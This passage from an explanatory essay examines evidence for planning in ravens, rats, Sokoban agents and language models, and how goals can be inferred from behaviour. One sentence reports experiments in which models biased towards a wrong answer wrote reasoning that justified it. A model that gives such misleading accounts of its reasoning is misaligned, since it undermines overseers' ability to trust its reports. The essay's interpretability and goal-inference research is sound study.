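| 8 rewarded exchanges | 3.15 | 0.85 |
| 35 rewarded exchanges | 5.98 | 0.99 |
| 35 rewarded exchanges, but situations have no values | 0.00 | 0.19 |

After 35 exchanges, the simulated raven nearly always chooses the cap at the first test, although it has no representation of the cap's future use. It would also pass a test of self-control. If taking the small piece of food has a value of 2, adding that option lowers the chance of choosing the cap only to 0.97. The last row shows why people may have underestimated this kind of learning. In the simplest theories, only acts have values, so an act that never brings food immediately is worth nothing.

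Lind's full simulations, with 500 simulated animals in each, matched the main results of both studies. They also reproduced the finding that the ravens did better than the apes, which had less training and no chance to learn that the other objects were useless. However, the real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones. Lind suggested that this might be because the real ravens had been raised by people and were used to experiments.

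The model fit the last ape experiment worst. In that experiment, apes new to the tests got the reward for bringing back a hook, without having to use it. If the earlier apes had learned only that carrying a hook back led to a reward, these apes should have learned it too. But they brought one on only 2 of 16 occasions, fewer than the model predicted. Lind could reduce the difference by increasing the model's penalty for carrying the hook, and some of the apes never attempted the problem. The result is therefore only a slight reason to doubt the model.

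Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal cannot currently perceive, in an area for which it has no special predisposition. This definition does not mention imagination, and Lind pointed out that his model meets it. But the model does not have a fore-plan, because when it picks up the cap, nothing in it represents handing the cap over. The simulations show that real ravens' choices are poor evidence for such a representation, but not that ravens lack one.

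A better test would make the right choice depend on something the animal has only just found out. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), crows saw an apparatus containing food, chose from five objects five minutes later, and reached the apparatus ten minutes after that. Boeckle and colleagues concluded that the crows were planning for a specific event. If different apparatuses need different tools, a general liking for one tool will not be enough. But the crows had learned this sequence of events beforehand, and a crow could learn to take one object after seeing one apparatus and a different object after seeing another. These would be habits, like the four in the two-step task.

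Lind recommended testing animals without rewards, as experimenters do after devaluing a food. Devaluation would be a good test here. Suppose a raven can exchange a stone for one food and a bottle cap for another, and it eats its fill of the second food just before it chooses. In Lind's model, the value of picking up the cap stays the same until the raven has exchanged caps again and found the result disappointing. A raven that expects the cap to bring a food it no longer wants should prefer the stone straight away. An immediate preference for the stone would show that the raven had an end in view when it chose, but not that it had worked out the means, because the experimenters had taught it how to use both objects.

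### Paths in the brain

A fore-plan is inside the animal, so behaviour is only indirect evidence of it. Neuroscientists have looked for something like a fore-plan in the rat hippocampus, which contains place cells. Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in one place. When a rat runs across a room, its place cells fire in the order in which it passes their places. When it stops, the cells sometimes fire in sequence again, much faster, as if the rat were making the journey in a tenth of a second. Researchers call this replay, and by recording from many cells at once, they can work out which path a sequence represents.

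Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from up to 250 cells at a time in four rats as they searched for liquid chocolate in a square arena, two metres across, with 36 wells. In each round, the rat first had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well. The next chocolate was in a "home" well, which stayed the same all day but changed from day to day. For the first 19 rounds of a day, the rat set off for home from a different well each time, so it had never made that particular journey before.

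While a rat paused away from home, its place cells often produced sequences that began where it was and ended at the home well. These sequences matched the path it was about to take better than the path it had just taken, even during the first 19 rounds. They also matched its coming path better than the direction it was facing, so they did not simply represent whatever was in front of it. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences still matched its coming path, and they represented the home well less.

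If these sequences help to guide the rat, they are about the closest thing to a fore-plan that anyone has found in an animal, because they represent a route to a wanted place before the rat first takes it. But a sequence might match the coming path without affecting it. The rat was about to go to the home well, but it had also received chocolate there many times that day, so the well would have been prominent in its memory. Memory alone could therefore have produced sequences that ended there.

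Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, designed a task to separate these possibilities. Four rats worked in an eight-arm maze where only one arm gave a large reward. After that arm had given the reward 4 to 15 times, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it. Before each choice, the rat had to keep its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to replay and, if it could, to plan.

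The rats were neither more nor less likely to choose an arm if they had replayed it beforehand. They tended to replay arms that had been rewarding in the past, even if they no longer were, and arms that they had not visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps to store and maintain memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

This is a strong reason not to treat replay in general as planning. It explains less well why the sequences in the open arena matched the paths the rats were about to take when they were not going home. The tasks also differed, because a rat in the maze that remembered the right arm already knew how to get there, while a rat in the arena often had to reach the home well from a new starting point. Rats may use replay for planning when they need a new route and for memory when they don't.

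Research in people offers some support for this. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After they had learned the outcome and had nothing to decide, they replayed paths they had visited less recently. This shows that the two findings in rats need not conflict, though it does not show that rats do the same.

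Other results count against a large role for replay in planning. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes rats in a maze where some arms gave shocks. Nearly all of their replay happened at the reward site between trials, and very little happened at the choice point. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, rats took a detour of their own accord. Faster-than-life sequences representing the detour appeared while the rats were running, before any replay of it appeared while they were resting, so replay could not have created those sequences.

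*Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* examined journeys over unfamiliar ground. Rats saw food in an arm of a maze that they had not yet been able to enter. While they rested, their place cells seemed to fire in an order that matched their later runs along that arm. However, reviewers of the study pointed out that the sequences ran backwards as often as forwards. A rat imagining its way to the food should presumably have favoured the forward direction.

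### Knowing where the goal is

The sequences that appear while a rat is moving are called theta sweeps. The hippocampus has a rhythm of about 6 to 12 cycles a second, and within each cycle the active cells represent places further and further from the rat. The rat may be looking ahead along its path. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, using recordings from a maze where a rat often could not go straight to its goal.

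The maze consisted of platforms that experimenters could raise and lower. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds, often turning in circles, and then two neighbouring platforms came up and it had to step onto one of them. The step could take it sideways or away from the goal. In all five rats, the sweeps pointed towards the remembered goal, largely regardless of which way the rat was facing or moving. In the last five seconds of the wait, they pointed to the goal more accurately before correct choices than before mistakes, even after Yu and colleagues allowed for the rat's distance from the goal. But the sweeps' direction did not predict which way the rat would move next.

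Yu and colleagues describe the sweeps as a basis for planning. They are at least good evidence that a rat represents where it wants to go while it is on its way there, and their link with correct choices suggests that this representation helps to guide it. This makes the sweeps evidence of an end in view, but much weaker evidence of a fore-plan, because the direction to a goal does not specify a route. During the wait, the rat did not know which two platforms it would be able to choose from, so it could not have worked out its next step. Similarly, a dog at a wall could represent the direction of its bowl through the wall and still not know which way to go round.

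Yu and colleagues also reanalysed the recordings from Pfeiffer and Foster's arena and found that the sweeps pointed towards the home well there too, more strongly when the rats were going home than when they were searching. In an open arena, a rat can head straight for the goal, so once it represents the goal's direction it has little left to work out. Pfeiffer and Foster said it was unknown whether rats could use these sequences to find the best path around barriers. Until someone shows that they can, the sequences are good evidence that a rat can represent a new journey before making it, but not that it can solve a difficult problem that way.

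It is also unclear how much rats need these sequences. Pfeiffer and Foster mention experiments in which electrical stimulation interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany replay in waking rats. This impaired the rats' memory for what they had just done, but not for fixed facts about the task. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals could take new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus. The mutant mice without a hippocampus could also learn their way to water in a labyrinth. Some other part of the brain may do the planning in these cases, or the animal may not need a plan if it knows where the goal is and nothing is in the way.

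## Do artificial agents work out the means before acting?

It is easier to test whether internal activity affects behaviour in an artificial neural network than in a rat, where swapping one sequence of place-cell activity for another is difficult. The network turns an input, such as the layout of a game board, into an output, such as a move, through several layers of simple calculations. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Researchers can record every activation, change some of them, and rerun the same situation with everything else identical.

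Before anyone used these methods to look for plans, two critics argued that artificial intelligence had overemphasised planning. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people draw on plans when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids from the bank, but once in the water she has to rely on her skill to respond to the currents. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots can behave competently without a central model of the world. He built robots in layers that each linked sensing directly to action. For example, one layer might avoid obstacles while another made the robot wander.

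Like the ten gaps in the fence, Brooks's robots show that competent behaviour does not require a plan, though some machines may still have one. Suchman's argument is more of a warning that a plan found inside an agent may not explain what the agent does. The canoeist has a plan, but it may have little to do with how she gets past a particular rock.

### Reading and altering a network

To probe a network, researchers record its activations on many occasions, along with what it did later. They train a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict the later act from the earlier activations, and then test the probe on new occasions. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about what the agent will do.

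A probe's success at predicting an agent's future actions from its activations is weak evidence that the agent has a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that only produces 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though producing that sequence takes no planning. A network can also contain information that it never uses. And if the activations include a copy of the game board, a powerful enough probe could learn to find good moves from that copy, whether or not the agent had found them.

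Intervention is a stronger test. Researchers change the activations that seem to represent the plan and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. But a large enough change to almost any part of a network will disrupt its behaviour, so researchers need to compare their change with a random one of the same size. A change made just before the output may also produce a particular act directly, without involving any plan. The evidence is most convincing when researchers make the change well before the act and the agent then performs a series of acts that fits the new plan.

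### Pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. An agent that could foresee this would have a considerable advantage.

Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They used standard model-free training, in which rewards gradually change which moves a network favours, and built in no planning procedure. But they gave each network a memory and let it repeat its calculations several times before each move, so it could develop a procedure of its own. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that these agents play very well, and better with extra time to compute before they act.

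Extra time would help an agent that plans, but it might also help one whose complicated learned rules take several steps to apply. Bush and colleagues therefore trained an agent of this type and examined its internal activations. The agent has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. For each square, the researchers used probes to try to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The simplest probes were given only one layer's 32 activations for the square.

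These probes did far better than probes that saw the board itself, but that comparison is an easier test than it sounds, because the board probes saw only one square, or a patch of nine, and had no information about the boxes elsewhere. The pattern of the predictions across the board is more persuasive, because they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent seemed to start with a short route that would not work, then replace it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the decoded paths predicted its later actions more accurately.

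For the interventions, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the pattern that meant "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. In 200 levels where the agent could walk along either route, adding these patterns in the last layer made it solve the level by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar size. In another 200 levels, where a box could be pushed along either route, the figures were 80.6 per cent and 4.1 per cent.

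The researchers marked only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest. But they also marked the short route as "never" at every step, so the agent was not acting on a single intervention made at the start. In their examples, the decoded path followed the long route after four steps, which suggests that the agent's own plan changed as well.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how such a network builds these paths. Some groups of activations, which they call path channels, each stand for one direction. A high value in the "right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box there to the right. If a box is a few squares to the left of a target, the network's learned connections extend the "right" values one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until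 they meet. If a wall blocks the path, negative values spread back from the wall and cancel the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

This mechanism makes it much harder to explain the paths as a by-product of complicated habits. The connections encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network uses something like knowledge of the effects of its actions. It also rejects routes that would fail before trying them on the board. By the definition used here, the agent has a fore-plan, and the evidence for it is much better than any that researchers have from an animal. Most of that evidence still concerns one small game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan in any environment.

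### Choosing a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. To end a line of verse with a rhyme, it could start the line without a rhyme in mind and look for a rhyming word only at the end, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads up to it.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. In one example, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and added a second line ending in "rabbit". The team used a tool that breaks a model's activations down into millions of components called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written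 any of the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) cites the original report's finding that, in a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. But the team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always choose the word in advance.

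In this example, "rabbit" is the end and the words leading up to it are the means. Choosing "rabbit" early gives the model something like an end in view, and the change in wording suggests that this end guides the means. The change does not show that the model had represented the phrase "like a starving" before writing it. The evidence here concerns only the final word, whereas the Sokoban agent represents a whole route.

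Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment on a closed model, so several researchers tried similar tests on open ones. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and those with another, then added it to the activations at the end of a first line. One model's second line then ended "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". The researchers tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the method worked on all but the models worst at rhyming. To check whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme, they gave the model each second line without the first, removed the last word, and had the model fill it in. The model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and did about as well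 on lines written with the altered activations.

Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning a universal mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious about the Qwen-3 models they tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters. They count an early representation as planning only if it causes both the later word and the model's preparation for that word. In the larger models, altering the activations at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the new second lines did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original second lines did. Hanna and Ameisen kept the altered activations in place during this comparison. Those activations might have produced the rhyme whatever words came before it, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

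Hanna and Ameisen did find preparation over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". The largest model usually managed this, whereas the smallest always wrote "a". When they removed the features for the coming noun, the models that had written "an" correctly did worse. This looks like an end guiding a means, although the end is only one word away. The two groups' results are compatible if most open models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words of a line.

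The method that Maar and colleagues used on most of the models also allows a simpler explanation. A model might begin the second line without having chosen a rhyme, and use the last word of the first line only when a rhyme is due. Changing the activations at that word would then change the rhyme even if the model hadn't planned it. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by altering the activations at that word, but in only a few by altering them at the line break that follows.

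In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both methods to study the line break. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme there in the larger models of three families. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but hardly ever in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line, although the line break also contained information about the rhyme. From the probes alone, one would have concluded that all three models had the same plan.

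Jacopin tried four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In 703 of 720 lines, adding a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break made that word the first word of the line and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing.

| Model | Could researchers detect the coming rhyme at the line break? | Did changing the line break change the rhyme? |
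|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | In about half of the poems | Yes, 70% of the time |
| Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | Yes | Yes, up to 63% of the time |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B (Ma and Rui) | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters (Jacopin) | No | Hardly ever |

Jacopin describes his result as limiting the original finding, not refuting it. This seems fair, since he found his features differently and his models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. There is good evidence that Haiku and Gemma-3-27B settle on a rhyme before starting the line, but poor evidence that most of the other models do. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B. But several of these abilities grow with size within a model family, so it would be risky to assume that the much larger closed models of 2026 lack them.

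### A language model in a maze

A drawback of couplets is that the agent's surroundings never change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B on a task more like that of the dog at the wall. The model was given a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and had to reach the goal one step at a time.

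GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before each move, but the written plan may not be what guides the move. Suchman makes a similar point about people. Maar and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Arghal and colleagues therefore also looked at the model's activations before and after the written reasoning.

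They first used probes to decode what the model represented about the grid. The decoded maps were about 75 per cent accurate before the model reasoned and 60 per cent accurate afterwards. They were blurry, but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then compared each move with the best moves on the decoded map, and on average 82.5 per cent matched. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were correct on the decoded one.

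Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction. This possibility matters because an observer who sees only the wrong move cannot distinguish the two. However, the 57.9 per cent needs a baseline. One or two of the four possible moves usually lead towards any given goal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make perhaps a quarter to a half of the mistakes look right. The real grid also predicted about 87 per cent of the moves, slightly more than the decoded map did. The researchers improved on the decoded map's result by allowing for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but that also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

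They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves together. After the reasoning, their best probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before it and 25 per cent for guessing. For the first five moves together, activations from before the reasoning gave better results, but the probe still got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Beating random guessing is weak evidence of a plan, since a probe that detected only that the goal was down and to the right could do so by a wide margin.

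Arghal and colleagues also intervened on the model by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Altering activations at the grid text is much like showing the model a different grid, and altering them just before the answer is very close to changing the output directly. The study therefore gives some evidence that the model represents the goal's position and a few coming moves, but not that those representations guide what it does.

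### Does a capable agent need a model of the world?

A network that could reach a goal in every grid would seem to need some knowledge of how grids work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a theorem based on this intuition: an outsider could approximately reconstruct how an environment works just by giving an agent goals and recording its choices. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), the theorem assumes that the agent is general, meaning that it can pursue a wide enough range of goals, and that it performs close to optimally on them. It also assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random and can observe its environment fully. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that are less general, choose partly at random and see only part of their environment.

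An invented example shows how choices can reveal this knowledge. Suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. Before an agent pulls the lever 100 times, an observer lets it choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If *k* is 10, a good agent chooses "more", and if *k* is 60 it chooses "at most". The chance of at most 29 openings is about 0.46, and the chance of at most 30 is about 0.55, so the best choice changes between *k* = 29 and *k* = 30. The observer can find this point by trying different values of *k*, and conclude that the lever works about 30 per cent of the time without the agent having to state the figure.

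*General agents contain world models* concludes that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must encode a world model in its activations, since its choices depend on them. However, an agent could satisfy the theorem's assumptions without planning. For example, it could use an enormous table that lists the best act for every goal in every situation. An observer could recover the lever's 30 per cent from the place where the table's entries switch, but the agent would only look up an entry, without predicting what the lever will do or comparing one series of acts with another. Like a successful probe, the theorem shows that the information is there but not how the agent uses it.

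The table would be far too large to build for any interesting environment, so a real agent with such general abilities would probably have to work some things out as it went along. This practical argument for planning is not part of the proof. We can also infer little about narrow agents from the theorem. For example, a dog that can open one gate has not shown that it can reach a wide range of goals.

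### Trial and error can produce a planner

The Sokoban agents learned by trial and error in much the sense Thorndike described. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies whose future paths were easier to decode also gained more from extra time before acting, which suggests planning developed gradually because it helped the agent win.

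*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study by Taufeeque and others, found that the benefit of extra time to compute appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent no longer needed the time there. The agent also learned to pace about before committing itself, which gave it more time to compute. Someone who saw only the pacing might have thought it aimless.

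Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models may have little need to plan when they learn to predict existing text, because the text supplies the correct next word even if the model failed to prepare for it. A model that learns from the results of its own writing may be under more pressure to plan, because poor preparation affects what it writes next. They did not test this hypothesis.

The Sokoban agent's complete learning history, the kind Morgan wanted, is available. It would show early failures, lucky successes and a slow rise in skill. An observer could correctly conclude from it that the agent learned by trial and error, but not that it acts without a plan. Part of what the agent learned over millions of moves was a way of making plans, which it uses on levels it has never seen.

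## How far can goals be recovered from actions?

Researchers could look inside the Sokoban agent for the route it was about to take, but someone watching a dog, a stranger or a company's closed language model can usually observe only behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be heading to her next errand. People make guesses like these without effort, and Baker and colleagues tried to write down the calculation behind them.

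### Planning in reverse

A planner starts with a goal and works out which acts would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the acts and works out which goal would have led a planner to choose them. This requires an assumption about how goals lead to acts. Baker and colleagues assumed that an agent usually, but not always, takes the act that serves its goal best:

P(act, given the goal) = exp(βQ) / (sum of exp(βQ) over all the available acts)

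Q is the value of an act for that goal. In the mazes, an act has a lower value the further the agent would have to travel in total to reach the goal after choosing it. β is the agent's reliability. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β rises, it takes the best act more consistently.

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the observed acts is proportional to the probability of those acts under that goal, multiplied by the goal's prior probability. To compare two goals, or a plan with an accident, the observer multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio.

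Suppose a dog comes to a fork with food to the left and shade to the right, and going towards the one it wants is worth 1 more to it than going the other way. With β = 2, a dog that wants food goes left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a dog that wants shade goes left with probability about 0.12. Going left once therefore favours food over shade by a likelihood ratio of e², or about 7.4 to 1. If the dog goes left again at a second fork of the same kind, the combined ratio is about 55 to 1.

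| Reliability (β) | Chance of taking the better way | Ratio for food after one left turn | Ratio for food after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 148 | about 22,000 |

The same two turns are overwhelming evidence of the dog's goal if the dog is very reliable, but hardly any evidence if it is careless. An observer who overestimates the dog's reliability, β, will therefore be much too confident about its goal.

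How much an action reveals about the dog's goal also depends on the layout. If the dog could reach the shade equally well by either path, a dog that wanted shade would go left half the time, and one left turn would favour food by only 0.88/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If the food is in the shade under the same tree, every act has the same value for both goals, and the ratio stays at 1 however many visits the dog makes. Someone would have to move the bowl into the sun before the dog's next trip could show which of the two it wants.

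### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze. They told the participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

The most informative mazes had a wall with a gap in it. Place A was in the upper right corner and place B in the lower right. An alien going to B could save time by going through the gap. When it went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps led equally well to both. If the wall had no gap, the same detour did not make them favour A, because an alien going to B would also have had to go around the wall. People therefore took account of a route that the alien could have used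 but didn't.

Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with several models. A model in which the alien has one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings, and one in which it can change its goal reached 0.97. But a crude rule based only on the alien's latest step reached 0.96. All the models made similar predictions for most of the animations, so a high correlation is weak evidence that people use inverse planning. The better evidence is that the crude rule failed mainly in the mazes with a gap, where people were clearly using the earlier part of the path.

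Another experiment looked at errands on the way to a final goal. An observer can explain any path by supposing enough errands, so the model has to start by treating errands as unlikely. Suppose a woman walks home past the market, and the observer initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she regularly shops there. She would pass it with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.1 if she doesn't. After one trip past the market, the probability that she shops there is only 0.08, but after three trips that all pass it, the probability is 0.88.

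This calculation treats the trips as independent, which is more reasonable if she sets out from different places. Three trips from the same office could all pass the market because of a closed road or a habit. The 23 people in the experiment seemed to reason similarly. They were more likely to expect a detour from a new starting point if earlier detours had been large, or if the alien had passed through the same spot from several starting points.

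These experiments are good evidence of how people infer goals in simple mazes, but weaker evidence that the method finds the goals of real agents, because the researchers told people that the alien was intelligent and, in the first experiment, marked its possible goals. Bayes' rule only ranks the goals an observer has thought of. If the dog at the fork is after a rat that lives on the left, an observer who considers only food and shade will confidently choose food.

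Inverse planning is also a slightly misleading name, because the agent need not have planned. The formula uses the value of each act, wherever that value came from, so a dog that learned by trial and error can fit it very well. A dog that goes left out of habit when it is no longer hungry can also fit it very well, and an observer would then think it had a desire it no longer has.

### Different goals, same behaviour

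Researchers in artificial intelligence call a more general version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. They try to recover an agent's reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how good it is for the agent. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. They identified a key difficulty, which is that more than one reward function can make the same behaviour optimal.

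A reward function that assigns 0 to every situation fits any behaviour. An agent with this function cares about nothing, so all acts are equally good and whatever it does is optimal. This is an implausible account of a hungry dog, but the dog's behaviour alone does not rule it out.

An observer also can't separate how strongly an agent wants something from how reliably it chooses the better option. The formula contains only the product of β and Q, so a dog with β = 2 and a value difference of 1 chooses each option with the same probability as a dog with β = 1 and a value difference of 2. A dog that sometimes takes the wrong path may want the goal badly but choose carelessly, or it may be careful and just not want the goal much.

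Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. They resolve this problem for agents whose choices are partly random. Randomness helps because it shows how strong a preference is. An agent that always goes left reveals only that it prefers left. If it goes left 88 per cent of the time and we know that β, which measures how closely its choices follow reward, is 2, we can work out that left is worth 1 more than right. We still don't know whether the agent likes something on the left path or something the path leads to. To find out, we could block the path further along and see whether the agent still goes left.

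Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann discussed a more troubling ambiguity in 2018. A rational agent that wants as much food as possible always does whatever gets it the most food. So does a perfectly perverse agent that wants as little food as possible but always chooses the worst action for its goal. In the formula, the perverse agent has a β of −2 instead of 2 and a Q of −1 instead of 1, so the product of β and Q is 2 for both agents.

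Moving the food does not help distinguish the perverse explanation from the ordinary one, because the two minus signs cancel out in every maze. The perverse explanation is also hardly more complicated, and natural selection doesn't exclude it, since both agents get fed equally well. The best reason to reject it is probably that reliably pursuing something is part of what we mean by wanting it.

But milder cases are common. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and overestimate his chances, or he may know the odds and enjoy hoping. If he is told the true odds and stops, he was probably buying tickets because he overestimated his chances. If he keeps buying them, he may enjoy hoping, or he may not have believed what he was told. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the alien knew the whole maze. Arghal and colleagues mention a later proof, by Bellot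 and others, that differences between the world and the agent's picture of it strictly limit what its behaviour can reveal about its goals.

### Moving things about

An observer can remove many of these ambiguities by watching the agent in several environments, especially if the observer can design them. Suppose an agent wants exactly one of eight objects and always goes straight for it. The observer puts four on the left and four on the right and sees which way the agent goes. By regrouping the objects twice more, the observer can identify the one it wants, because three two-way choices can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 objects. If the agent goes toward the object only 88 per cent of the time, it will do so in all three tests with probability 0.88³, or about 0.68, so the observer would have to repeat the tests.

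According to Arghal and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an experimenter who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. Their result assumes that the agent observes everything, always acts optimally and pursues the same goal perfectly in every new environment. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

They ran such tests on a language model in a grid maze. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, which suggests that many of its failures happened because it lacked ability, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start with the goal, so it probably wasn't just favouring certain directions.

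They then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. Chance could account for much of the second figure, because a random move in a grid goes towards any given object roughly half the time. In mazes with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

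An observer with "get the key" on his list of goals might conclude that the model had a mild desire for keys, but it may instead have expected to need the key. The instructions explained keys and doors, and in other mazes, where the model had to fetch a key to unlock a door, it always succeeded. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could tell the model that the key is useless. If the model only expected to need the key, it should then ignore it.

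### Measuring goal-directedness

We can take one goal and measure how well it explains an agent's actions, rather than ask which goal the agent has. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2024. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that, under this measure, an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. The measure is lowest when the agent chooses at random and highest when it always takes the single best action.

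In a simplified example, a mouse passes ten forks in a maze, and at each fork one way leads towards some cheese and the other leads away from it. We choose the non-negative value of β that best predicts the mouse's choices, and count how many bits per fork this saves compared with guessing at random. The saving is 1 bit if the mouse goes towards the cheese all ten times, 0.53 bits if it does so nine times, and zero if it does so five times.

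A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0 for the goal of reaching cheese, even though it may be intent on avoiding cheese and would get a full score for that goal. So a low score shows only that one goal predicts the mouse's behaviour badly. A high score does not show that the mouse has an end in view either. A ball that rolls down a sloping maze to cheese at the bottom would get a full score, unless we also tested it with cheese at the top.

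Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. Some of their objections concern cases in which the goal cannot be reached. If the maze contains no cheese, no path is better than any other, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. The measure then gives 0, but they point out that this does not mean the mouse lacks the goal. This seems to be an objection to interpreting 0 as the absence of a goal, rather than to the score itself. A maze without cheese is a poor test of whether a mouse is looking for cheese, and the experimenter can use another maze.

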